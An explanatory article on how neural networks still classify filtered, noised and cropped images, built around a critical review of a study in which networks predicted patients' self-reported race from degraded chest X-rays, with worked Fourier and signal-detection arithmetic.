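# Why filtered, noised and cropped images still carry signal for neural networks

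## What do filtering, noising and cropping do to an image, and what is a shortcut?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several categories. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose internal numbers a computer adjusts using labelled examples. These networks can keep much of their accuracy on pictures that have been filtered, shrunk, cropped or covered in noise until a person sees nothing relevant in them. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) removed everything except the finest detail from photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories, and trained a network on what remained. That detail was nearly invisible to the eye, but the network named the right category about half the time, compared with one time in a thousand for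 guessing. In the best-known medical case, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, including some filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

### An image as a grid and as a sum of waves

A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually running from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids. The network works on these numbers directly, whereas a person sees them on a screen, where a difference of two or three steps out of 255 is easy to miss.

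The same grid can also be described as a sum of smooth ripples with different spacings and directions. Virtual Labs' *Fourier Transform*, a teaching page, explains that a ripple has a low spatial frequency if it varies slowly across the picture and a high one if it varies rapidly. The usual unit is cycles per image width. Low frequencies make up coarse shapes, such as the outline of a chest, and high frequencies make up grain and the sharpness of edges.

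The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds the strength of each ripple. For an image of N by N pixels, with brightness f(a,b) at row a and column b, it is

$$F(k,l)=\sum_{a=0}^{N-1}\sum_{b=0}^{N-1} f(a,b)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(ka+lb)/N}$$

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine wave that complete k cycles down the image and l cycles across it. According to a University of Edinburgh teaching page, F(k,l) is computed by multiplying the image by the wave, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products. If the image brightens and darkens in step with the wave, the products add up to a large F(k,l). Otherwise they mostly cancel. Each F(k,l) is a complex number whose size gives the wave's strength and whose angle gives its position. F(0,0), the value for the wave with no cycles, corresponds to the average brightness. An inverse transform adds all the waves back together to recover the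 original image, so the transform loses no information.

Filtering happens in the middle of that trip. Researchers lay out the values of F as a plane with zero frequency at the centre, so that distance from the centre measures how fine a ripple is. They set part of the plane to zero and then apply the inverse transform. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, the preprint of the X-ray study, used circular masks of diameter d:

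- A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies inside the circle and deletes the rest, which leaves a blurred image.
- A high-pass filter deletes the inside of the circle, average brightness included, and keeps the fine detail outside it.
- A band-pass filter has two diameters and keeps only the ring between the two circles.
- A notch filter deletes that ring and keeps everything else.

In an image 224 pixels wide, a high-pass filter with d = 100 removes every ripple with fewer than 50 cycles across the width. The remaining ripples repeat at least every four and a half pixels. These numbers are somewhat uncertain because, according to a figure caption in the preprint, "diameter" there means the mask's radius, which would double the cut-off. Yin and colleagues used square masks, so their filter widths do not convert exactly into circular ones.

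### Eight pixels by hand

A row of eight pixels can show what each filter does. In one dimension, the circles become cut-off points. The low-pass and high-pass filters below cut off at two cycles per row, and the band-pass and notch filters act on a band around one cycle per row. Values are rounded.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 136 | 122 | 102 | 74 | 68 | 74 | 102 | 122 |
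| Mean | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Slow wave (1 cycle) | 34 | 24 | 0 | −24 | −34 | −24 | 0 | 24 |
| Fast wave (4 cycles) | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| After low-pass | 134 | 124 | 100 | 76 | 66 | 76 | 100 | 124 |
| After high-pass | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| After band-pass | 34 | 24 | 0 | −24 | −34 | −24 | 0 | 24 |
| After notch | 102 | 98 | 102 | 98 | 102 | 98 | 102 | 98 |

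The pixels add up to 800, so the mean is 100. The fast wave changes sign at every pixel, so we find its strength by adding the pixels with alternating signs, 136 − 122 + 102 − 74 + 68 − 74 + 102 − 122 = 16, and dividing by eight, which gives 2. For the slow wave, we multiply the row by a single cycle of a cosine (1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71) and add the products, which gives about 136. The squares of those cosine values sum to four, so we divide by four and get a strength of 34. The strengths of the remaining frequencies are zero, apart from rounding.

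The high-pass row contains negative values, which a screen cannot display, so software typically adds a mid-grey of 128 and shows 130, 126, 130, 126 and so on. This looks like a flat grey strip to a viewer, but the values still alternate exactly. If rows from one category carry this fast wave and rows from another carry its mirror image, starting with −2, the alternating sum is 16 for the first category and −16 for the second. A program that checks the sign of this sum would classify every row correctly. The original row also gives 16, because the mean and the slow wave cancel out of the sum.

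Multiplying the high-pass row by thirty would turn it into visible stripes. Yin and colleagues similarly had to rescale the pixel values of their photographs before the surviving detail showed up in print. They also found that natural images concentrate most of their strength in the low frequencies. A high-pass filter therefore usually leaves small values, which look grey.

### Noise, blur, resolution, cropping and masking

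Noising adds random numbers to an image without removing any of it. With Gaussian noise, each pixel's number is drawn separately from a bell curve, which disturbs all frequencies equally on average. Because photographs are weakest in the high frequencies, the noise obscures fine detail first.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This acts as a low-pass filter that weakens higher frequencies progressively more. Reducing the resolution represents the image with fewer pixels. A 4-by-4-pixel version has only sixteen numbers and cannot represent a pattern that repeats more than twice across its width.

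Cropping keeps one part of an image and discards the rest, leaving the fine detail in that part unchanged. Masking replaces a region with a constant, such as black or the average colour. The outline of the mask stays in the image, so a mask drawn around an organ still shows the organ's size and shape.

### How a network learns, and how researchers score it

The first layer of a convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, often three by three, across the image. At each position, it multiplies a grid's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, which gives a map for each grid of where a certain local pattern occurs. Later layers do the same to those maps, and the last layer turns the result into one score per category.

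Training sets the network's weights. The program takes a batch of labelled images and computes a loss, which measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels. It then works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it slightly that way. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, used batches of 64 images and went through their training set 100 or 200 times. Nobody tells the network which pattern to use, so it can learn any pattern that lowers the loss.

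Researchers then test the network on images they held back. In medical papers, they call this internal validation if the images come from the same dataset as the training images. External validation uses a dataset from a source not used in training.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor score when most cases belong to one category. If nine patients in ten are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time. Medical studies therefore tend to report the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a classifier gives three ill patients scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy patients scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient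 (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Geirhos and colleagues found that one network answered "bottle" for almost every image with strong noise. Accuracy collapses in such a case, but the AUC may not, because the scores for "dog" can drop for every image and still be highest for images of dogs. An accuracy and an AUC measured on degraded images are therefore hard to compare.

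### Retraining on degraded images, or only testing on them

Experiments use degraded images in two ways, and reports often mix the two. In a retraining experiment, researchers train a new network on degraded images and test it on degraded images to find out whether information about the label remains. In a test-only experiment, they train a network on intact images and test it on degraded ones. Its score then depends on what the network relies on and on how it handles images unlike any in its training set.

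Testing an existing network on damaged pictures can give a very different result from training a new one on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the average colour. Their standard network scored 76.68% on clean pictures and 0.5% on the damaged ones, but new networks trained on damaged pictures reached 63.53%. Most of what the network needed was still in the damaged pictures, though the first test alone would have suggested that nearly all the information was gone.

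Hooker and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy problem with sixteen inputs, of which four carried the answer. They deleted the other twelve first. A retrained model kept its accuracy until the deletions reached the informative four, but the original model's accuracy fell well before that. This appears to be because all the inputs shared some noise, and the original model had been using the uninformative ones to subtract it.

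Comparisons with people depend just as much on the choice of design. In the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, three well-known networks trained on intact photographs did worse than people under noise, blur and high-pass filtering. Networks trained on a particular distortion beat people on it. But this skill was narrow. A network that had learned to cope with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fell to chance level on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. People recognize images about equally well under both kinds of noise.

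Retraining also has weaknesses. Mutual information measures how much seeing the picture reduces uncertainty about the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that it can stand in for the accuracy a retrained network could reach, because more mutual information generally leads to higher accuracy.

If a network classifies filtered images with high accuracy, the images must still contain information about their labels. The original images must have contained it too, because a filter that treats every image the same way cannot create it. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is missing, since this type of network may simply have failed to find it with the number of examples it was given.

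*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) raises the different objection that the retrained network is not the one being studied. A network may learn to recognise birds from the grain of their feathers when nothing else is left in the picture, but this does not show that a network trained on whole birds uses the grain.

Altering only the test images is the right design for that question, provided the results are interpreted carefully. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) removed whole frequency bands from the test images of networks they had already trained. If a network still recognised a category, it evidently did not need the missing bands. A failure may be due to either the missing information or the strange look of the input.

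In the X-ray preprint, Banerjee and colleagues retrained their networks on frequency-filtered images, reduced-resolution images and image patches. They applied noise, blur and masking of salient regions only to test images. A gap between results for blurred and low-pass-filtered X-rays is therefore weak evidence about which operation removes more information.

### Shortcuts and hidden cues

A network can also give right answers for reasons nobody intended. The current use of the word "shortcut" for this comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left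 or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when location no longer matched the category, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the two categories in the training data, so nothing in the data indicated that using location was wrong. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the observer. They add that a CNN could not have taken this shortcut because it applies the same weights at every position, so the available shortcuts depend on the network as well as the data.

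Their definition counts a decision rule as a shortcut only if it fails on different data. This is awkward in medicine, where a misleading cue may be present in every hospital tested. A slightly wider definition avoids the problem by counting any decision rule that works on the data at hand but relies on something other than what the task is meant to measure.

Some shortcuts are easy to see. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a network can learn to detect grass, and a person looking through the pictures can spot the problem. Wang and colleagues note that people can also spot colour patches and text added to an image, but that shortcuts already implicit in the data, such as a particular texture, are much harder to identify. A hidden cue is a property of an image that predicts the label but that a person looking at the image does not notice. The fast wave in the row of eight pixels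 would be an example.

Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The experimenters missed this cue because they were thinking about colour, so they were surprised that rats, which have poor colour vision, seemed to be using subtle differences in the colour of the walls.

A cue that people can't see can still be legitimate. A texture in lung tissue too fine for a radiologist to notice could be a real sign of disease, and finding such signs is one reason to use a network. But a scanner can also leave its own faint pattern in every image it takes. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to that scanner, the pattern also predicts the diagnosis, and a network in training has no way to distinguish it from a real sign of disease.

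## What happened when X-rays were degraded until no anatomy was visible?

Earlier research had found that networks for diagnosing chest X-rays wrongly labelled Black patients and women as healthy more often than White patients and men, although the networks received only the X-ray. To investigate this unexplained pattern, Gichoya and colleagues tested whether a network could tell a patient's race from such an image, which radiologists tend to assume nobody can do. They found that it could, and in most of their other experiments they tried to find out how.

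The study has two versions with different numbers. The preprint came out in July 2021 and the journal article in May 2022. Both are by the same team, but the preprint lists the names alphabetically and is therefore cited as Banerjee and colleagues. *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI* (Ridley, 2022) reports that the team made significant changes and added experiments over several rounds of peer review. The chest X-ray dataset used in nearly all the degradation experiments shrank from 371,858 images in the preprint to 228,915 in the article. The preprint gives full tables for those experiments, while the body of the article mostly gives ranges and curves.

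### Datasets, labels and networks

The labels were Asian, Black and White, and came from the patients' own descriptions of their race. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal category, and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. They left out Native American patients because there were too few to analyse, and Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them inconsistently.

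Three large collections of chest X-rays supplied most of the data. According to the article, MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, has 228,915 images of 53,073 patients. CheXpert, from Stanford, has 223,414 images of 65,400 patients, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta has 227,872 images of 90,518 patients. Black patients make up about 17% of MIMIC-CXR, 5% of CheXpert and 47% of the Emory collection. Six other datasets covered mammograms, X-rays of the hand and neck, and chest CT, a scan that produces a stack of cross-sections called slices.

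Banerjee and colleagues used three common CNN designs, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They then trained these networks on X-rays shrunk to 320 by 320 or 224 by 224 pixels, going through the training images between 10 and 20 times and randomly flipping, rotating and zooming them. For MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, they set aside 30% of the patients for testing. Each network chose among the three labels, and the team calculated an AUC for each label against the other two combined.

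All experiments in the preprint used the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The article also has no measures of how much results vary between runs, because the team considered its datasets and effects too large for this to matter. That is reasonable for a gap between 0.98 and 0.5, but not for small gaps. DenseNet-121 scored 0.94 for Black patients on intact MIMIC-CXR images and 0.96 after the team dimmed the brightest pixels, which cannot add information. Differences of about 0.02 between these experiments are therefore probably not meaningful.

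### Results on intact images

ResNet-34 reached AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the dataset it was trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two datasets. The lowest were 0.914 and 0.915, both for Asian patients at Emory. External validation is useful here because a quirk of one hospital's equipment would not help a network at another hospital unless both had the same quirk. It cannot rule out that the network relied on a practice common to all three datasets, which all came from the United States.

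Networks could also tell Black from White patients in other kinds of image, though less reliably. A CT network reached an AUC of 0.96 when the team averaged its predictions over all of a patient's slices, and 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside datasets. The AUC was 0.91 for neck X-rays, 0.81 for mammograms and 0.87 for hand X-rays. The hand result has a wide confidence interval, from 0.75 to 0.89, because the test set had only about 140 images. The hand and mammogram figures are also less settled, since another table in the article gives 0.91 for the hand and the preprint gives both 0.84 and 0.91 for mammograms.

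The evidence that people cannot do the same is thin. According to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop on Medical Image De-identification*, human radiologists perform randomly at this task. But Gichoya and colleagues list no test of radiologists among their experiments. They write only that experts generally consider the task impossible, which may well be true, and add their own impressions of the filtered images.

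### Body build, disease and other explanations

The team tested whether the networks were recognising ordinary differences between groups, such as weight or disease, by predicting race from hospital records without any image. With only the body-mass index (weight divided by the square of height), the AUC was 0.55 on CheXpert. Breast density gave 0.54 on the mammograms, or 0.61 together with age. The fourteen disease labels for each chest X-ray gave at most 0.61. A model for the Emory patients that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for networks that had the images.

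The other approach was to hold a variable fixed. AUCs were still between 0.91 and 0.95 among MIMIC-CXR images with no disease finding, and between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of patients with similar body-mass indices. The team also reasoned that if the networks were detecting the accumulated effects of disadvantage on health, race should be easier to recognise in older patients. In the preprint's tables, the AUC for Black patients was 0.95 under age 20 and 0.93 over 80, with no clear trend between. Results were also similar for men and women.

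These checks rule out the recorded variables as a complete explanation, but the records are much cruder than the images. Body-mass index is a single number, whereas a chest X-ray shows shoulder width and where the soft tissue lies. The fourteen yes-or-no labels omit how severe a disease is and where in the chest it is. A network could therefore use far more detail about build or disease than the comparison model could. Gichoya and colleagues partly accept this, writing that a combination of these and other features could be partially responsible.

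One result in the article fits poorly with the conclusion that disease does not matter. A network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with equal disease distribution had an AUC of 0.75 for Black patients. The preprint does not list this experiment, and the body of the article gives the number in a table without discussing it. If balancing the diseases meant discarding many images, the network may have had too few examples. Otherwise, differences in disease contributed more to the original score than the other checks suggest.

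The team also considered how the images were taken. Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location still recognised race. Performance fell on CheXphoto, a collection of photographs of CheXpert X-rays, but stayed above chance. Both the preprint and the article also rely on all patients within MIMIC-CXR, and within CheXpert, having been imaged in the same places and by the same processes. Banerjee and colleagues describe those processes as independent of race in the preprint, but write "presumably independently of race" in the article, which is more accurate because patients at the same hospital may not all have had the same machine, exposure or position.

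### Filtering, shrinking and cropping, with retraining

On MIMIC-CXR, the team retrained networks for some kinds of degradation and only tested an existing network on others. The table below gives the results from the preprint. Ranges cover the three racial groups, except in the rows for frequency rings and ninths of the image. Those rows are for White patients against the others, and their ranges cover the different rings or ninths.

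| Change to the X-ray | New network trained? | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| None (DenseNet-121) | – | 0.93–0.94 |
| Keeping one narrow frequency ring | Yes | 0.75–0.87 |
| Deleting one narrow frequency ring | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Shrinking to 4×4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Blacking out one ninth | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Keeping only one ninth | Yes | 0.60–0.88 |
| Adding noise | No | 0.64–0.72 |
| Blurring | No | 0.59–0.64 |
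| Keeping only the lungs | No | 0.68–0.74 |
| Removing the lungs | No | 0.85–0.87 |
| Covering the regions most important to the network | No | 0.79–0.88 |

In the best-known result, Gichoya and colleagues report that performance on high-pass filtered images stayed high up to a filter diameter of 100, although the images no longer had any discernible anatomy. The low-pass result is less surprising, because performance dropped at a diameter of about 10, by which point the images also looked badly degraded.

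The band-pass and notch filters show more precisely which frequencies carry the signal. Each row below gives the scores of two networks for one ring of the frequency plane, one trained on that ring alone and the other on all the other frequencies.

| Ring (diameters) | Only this ring | Everything except this ring |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25–50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
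| 75–100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100–125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125–150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

A classifier could do fairly well with nearly any single ring of frequencies, and it didn't need any particular one. Wider rings did better, reaching an AUC of 0.91 for all frequencies between 10 and 75. Even a notch filter that deleted everything from 10 to 150 left an AUC of 0.82. The finest ring may have scored low because it contained only diagonal ripples. This would be the case if the stated diameters are really radii, as one caption in the preprint says, because the ring would then lie beyond 112 cycles, the limit for horizontal and vertical ripples in a 224-pixel image.

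Gichoya and colleagues conclude that features relevant to race are present throughout the frequency spectrum. The numbers support this, but there need not be many separate features. A sharp edge, such as the border of a rib, is a sum of ripples of many frequencies, so one difference in anatomy could leave a trace in every frequency band.

The team also trained ResNet-34 on progressively smaller images. Its AUCs were still 0.95 to 0.96 at 160 by 160 pixels, but fell to between 0.90 and 0.92 at 80 by 80, about 0.79 at 32 by 32 and about 0.72 at 16 by 16. This agrees with the low-pass result, because a low-pass filter set to 10 leaves about as much detail as fits in an image ten pixels wide if that number is a diameter, or twenty pixels wide if it is a radius.

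At 4 by 4 pixels, where nothing resembles a chest, the AUC was 0.63 for Black and White patients and 0.66 for Asian patients. This is clearly better than guessing, but about the same as the model for the Emory patients achieved from age, sex, disease and build. Sixteen average brightness values could reflect the patient's size or position in the frame. The 4-by-4 result can therefore be explained without a subtle signal, unlike the high scores on high-pass images.

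To find where in the image the signal lay, the team divided each X-ray into a three-by-three grid. They first trained networks on images with one ninth blacked out, and it made almost no difference which ninth was missing. This is evidence against one simple shortcut, relying on the small metal or printed markers that hospitals place near a corner of the image. A network that depended on a marker in the top right should have failed when that corner was blacked out.

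Next, they enlarged a single ninth to full size and trained a network on it alone. According to the article, one ninth was in most cases enough for performance "almost identical to using the entire image". The preprint's table does not bear this out:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With the whole image, DenseNet-121 ranks 6% of pairs of patients in the wrong order (an AUC of 0.94). With only a ninth of the image, it gets 12% or 13% wrong using a cell from the top row, 18% or 19% using one from the middle row, and 40% using the bottom centre. "Almost identical" overstates the similarity for the top row and is wrong for the other six cells. However, 0.94 may be slightly too high a baseline. Blacking out a ninth or deleting even the finest frequency ring gave about 0.91, so the networks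 in these experiments might have scored only 0.91 on whole images too. The top row would then be close to the full image, but the middle and bottom rows would still fall well short. A ninth of a chest X-ray still carries a striking amount of information about race, but some parts carry much more than others.

The team also tested whether the networks relied on bone density. Black patients have a higher average bone density than White patients, and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray, so the researchers capped all pixels at 60% of full brightness and retrained the networks. AUCs for Black patients were 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and about 0.94 on CheXpert, so the brightest pixels were not essential. But the cap leaves the outline of the bones in place, and the team acknowledges that it could not check how much bone was still visible.

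### Noise, blur and masks, without retraining

The remaining experiments used a DenseNet-121 trained only on intact X-rays. The noise had a variance of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise at that level typically changes a pixel by about a third of the range from black to white.

The results of these two experiments are reported inconsistently. In the text of both the article and the preprint, Gichoya and colleagues give AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones. But the preprint's supplementary table gives 0.64 to 0.72 for noise and 0.59 to 0.64 for blur. The text's range for blur is the same as the table's range for noise, so someone may have misread a row or updated one place and not the other. In either case, the AUC dropped sharply from 0.93 or 0.94, which seems inconsistent with the article's claim that adding noise did not mitigate the ability to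 detect race. A network trained on noisy images might have done much better, but the team did not train one.

To compare the lungs with the rest of the chest, the team outlined the lungs with an automatic program and checked the outlines by hand. Using about 2,700 X-rays, they tested the network on images showing only the lungs and on images showing everything else. It did clearly better without the lungs (0.85 to 0.87) than with the lungs alone (0.68 to 0.74). Gichoya and colleagues infer that the network probably combined information from both. That seems right for this network, but the experiment does not establish how much information the lungs hold. The network was trained only on whole chests, so lungs on a blank background were unfamiliar input, and the images without the lungs still showed their outline.

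The last experiment used saliency maps, which colour the regions of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. The team covered the highlighted region of each X-ray with a rectangle and tested the network again. The preprint's table lists AUCs of 0.88 for Asian patients and 0.79 for Black and White patients, but its text describes a slight decrease to values above 0.86. The article reports 0.67 or higher. These numbers cannot all describe the same run, and whether the drop was modest or severe depends on which is right.

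Radiologists on the team also examined the saliency maps and found no anatomical structure that stood out consistently. The maps may be a weak tool for finding one. *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods* later compared eight ways of producing them for a race-detecting network and found that the size of the highlighted region is crucial. Covering a large rectangle removes much of the chest along with whatever the network was using.

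### A conflicting result, and what the authors conclude

Gichoya and colleagues discuss one study that disagrees with theirs, in which Jabbour and colleagues predicted race from 1,296 chest X-rays at a single institution with an AUC of only 0.66 (interval 0.54 to 0.79). Gichoya and colleagues note that Jabbour and colleagues first trained their network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted only its final layers on their own data, and that a mismatch between the labels may have lowered performance. They could not test this because they had no access to Jabbour and colleagues' dataset.

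Reusing a network's earlier layers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a disease-detection network to predict race and still got AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86, though with far more images. The other dataset's small size seems a likelier cause, although Gichoya and colleagues do not raise it. In another negative result, cited in the article's review of earlier research, Pierson and colleagues found that a network for grading arthritis in knee X-rays could not identify patients' race.

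The article's main conclusion is that information about race is easy for a network to learn and extremely difficult to isolate. The first claim is well supported, since retrained networks beat chance even on heavily altered images. The second is based on a limited search that found nothing, since frequency and location are only two ways to look for a cue. If images from one group had slightly higher overall contrast, for instance, the difference would affect every frequency ring and every ninth of the picture. These experiments would then detect it everywhere without identifying it, whether it came from the patients' bodies or from how the hospital took the images.

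Gichoya and colleagues argue that making medical networks "colorblind" by removing racial information from images could be impossible. They recommend instead checking each network's performance by race, sex and age, and designing networks to produce equal outcomes. Their experiments suggest that crude ways of removing racial information won't work, because an image loses its diagnostic value long before it loses all trace of race. They did not try a method designed to remove only that information.

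The researchers also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. This combines other researchers' finding of unequal performance with this team's separate finding that networks can recognise race. They acknowledge on the same page that the study established no new disparities. The team trained the networks in its results to recognise race, using race labels, so their scores don't show whether a network trained to diagnose pneumonia would use the same information.

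## How can a network read what a person cannot see?

A radiologist can see no anatomy in an X-ray that has gone through a high-pass filter of diameter 100, yet a network trained on such images still scores well. An image can contain information that a person cannot see, and simple arithmetic helps a lot in working out whether that information is there.

### How much a filter removes

A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, and its Fourier transform has the same number of coefficients, the values F(k,l) that record one ripple each. A high-pass filter of diameter 100 sets every coefficient within 50 cycles of the centre to zero. Their share of the total is the area of the circle divided by the area of the square:

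$$\frac{\pi\cdot 50^2}{224^2}\approx 0.16$$

The high-pass filter therefore leaves 84% of the coefficients, about 42,000, untouched. A low-pass filter of diameter 10, the setting at which the X-ray networks' performance began to drop, keeps only about 80, though both filters ruin the picture for a person. If "diameter" means radius, as one caption in the preprint indicates, the high-pass filter removes 63% of the coefficients and still leaves about 19,000.

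This count assumes that Banerjee and colleagues filtered the images at 224 by 224 pixels, the input size they list for their network. They do not state the size at which they filtered. If they filtered larger originals and then shrank them, the circle covered a much smaller share of the original coefficients. The network's input would still lack roughly the same ripples, because shrinking a picture doesn't change how many cycles fit across its width.

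The missing 16% matters so much to the eye because it holds most of the contrast. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, take the power of natural images (the squared strength of their ripples) to fall roughly as one over the frequency squared. Doubling the frequency then cuts the power of each coefficient to a quarter, but a ring twice as far out and twice as wide has four times as many coefficients, so every doubling carries the same total power. There are about 5.6 doublings between 1 and 50 cycles, and about 1.7 between 50 cycles and the corners of the frequency plane, at about 158. Beyond 112 cycles, only the diagonal parts of the rings fit inside the square, so those 1.7 doublings hold about as much power as 1.3 full ones. On this estimate, the deleted circle holds around four fifths of the variation in brightness.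 The fraction is only a guide, because X-rays may not follow the rule for photographs.

Even a large number of surviving coefficients may include no useful ones, but a classifier may not need many. Wang and colleagues found that networks could recognise some categories from a selected 5% of the frequencies.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that images in category A are brighter on average than images in category B by δ grey levels, and that every pixel also has its own random noise with standard deviation σ. A single pixel is almost worthless as evidence if δ is much smaller than σ. Averaging n pixels leaves the gap at δ but shrinks the noise to σ/√n, because independent errors partly cancel. The gap divided by the remaining noise is called d′ ("d-prime"):

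$$d'=\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma},\qquad \text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because the AUC compares one image from each category. Both averages contain noise, so the noise in their difference is √2 times the noise in either one.

With δ = 0.5 and σ = 10, one pixel gives d′ = 0.05 and an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. A 20-by-20 crop has 400 pixels, each no more informative than that one, but combining them raises d′ to 1 and the AUC to 0.76.

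A high-pass filter erases this cue by removing F(0,0), the average brightness, so both categories have the same mean and the AUC drops to 0.5.

Now suppose the two categories have equal brightness but different grain, with the noise having a standard deviation of 10 grey levels in one and 10.5 in the other. Average brightness can't distinguish them, but a program can measure how widely the pixels scatter. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 100 in one category and 110.25 in the other. An estimate of the variance from n pixels is typically off by a fraction √(2/n), which for 400 pixels is about 7%, or an average of 7.4 across the two categories. The gap of 10.25 gives a d′ of about 1.38 and an AUC of just over 0.83.

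This cue survives high-pass filtering because pixel-by-pixel noise is, on average, equally strong at all frequencies. Deleting 16% of the frequency coefficients does about as much harm as losing 16% of the pixels.

| Part of a 224×224 image | Brightness cue | Grain cue | Grain cue after high-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10×10 crop | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 20×20 crop | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
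| One ninth of the image | 0.996 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

One ninth of the image has about 5,575 pixels, which is more than a network needs to detect either cue, so discarding the other eight ninths barely affects detection. A classifier can therefore do well on a small crop when a cue is spread over the whole picture, and blacking out any one region may make no difference.

The calculation overstates the evidence in real images, partly because it treats every pixel's noise as independent. Noise in neighbouring pixels tends to be correlated, so the effective n is smaller than the number of pixels. If each 5-by-5 block carried only as much evidence as one independent pixel, the 20-by-20 crop would be worth 16 pixels, and its AUC for brightness would fall from 0.76 to 0.56. One ninth of the image would reach 0.70 and the whole image 0.94, so the classifier would have no surplus evidence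 to lose to cropping.

Images in the same category also differ from one another, for example because one patient is larger or gets a slightly longer exposure. If average brightness varied between patients by 5 grey levels, a gap of 0.5 between the categories could not give a d′ above 0.1, or an AUC above 0.53, however many pixels the classifier averaged. Similarly, if grain varied by 0.5 grey levels within each category, the AUC from grain could not exceed 0.76.

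The sums show that invisible differences can add up to a strong signal, but not that they did so in any particular dataset. A cue spread evenly across the picture should work equally well in every part of it. The X-ray networks' scores on single ninths of the image ranged from 0.60 to 0.88, so evenly spread grain cannot fully explain their results.

### How a CNN does the averaging

Convolution and pooling, two standard parts of a CNN, are enough to measure grain. A very small convolution filter can subtract each pixel's right-hand neighbour from the pixel itself. In smooth parts of the picture the two values nearly cancel, so broad shapes mostly disappear and the noise stays. Subtracting two independent noisy values multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by √2, to 14.1 in the fine-grained category and 14.8 in the coarser one.

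These differences are negative as often as positive, and they average zero in both categories. CNNs usually follow a convolution with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. After that step the averages are about 5.64 and 5.92, so the difference in grain strength now appears in the average.

The remaining operation is global average pooling, which replaces a map of filter outputs with its average. ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet, the three designs in the X-ray study, all do this near the end. Over roughly 50,000 positions, the average is typically off by about 0.04, compared with a gap of 0.28 between the categories. The last layer only has to compare the result with a threshold of about 5.78. For the brightness cue, a filter with nine equal weights could replace the subtraction.

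Real networks spread this work over many layers, but the principle is the same. When a 224-pixel image reaches the pooling step in ResNet or DenseNet, the map is only seven positions wide, and each position summarises a large, overlapping part of the picture. Pooling discards a pattern's location and keeps its average strength, which a crop estimates nearly as well as the whole image does. Banerjee and colleagues also enlarged their crops to full size, which makes the grain three times coarser, but a retrained network can learn filters that match the coarser grain.

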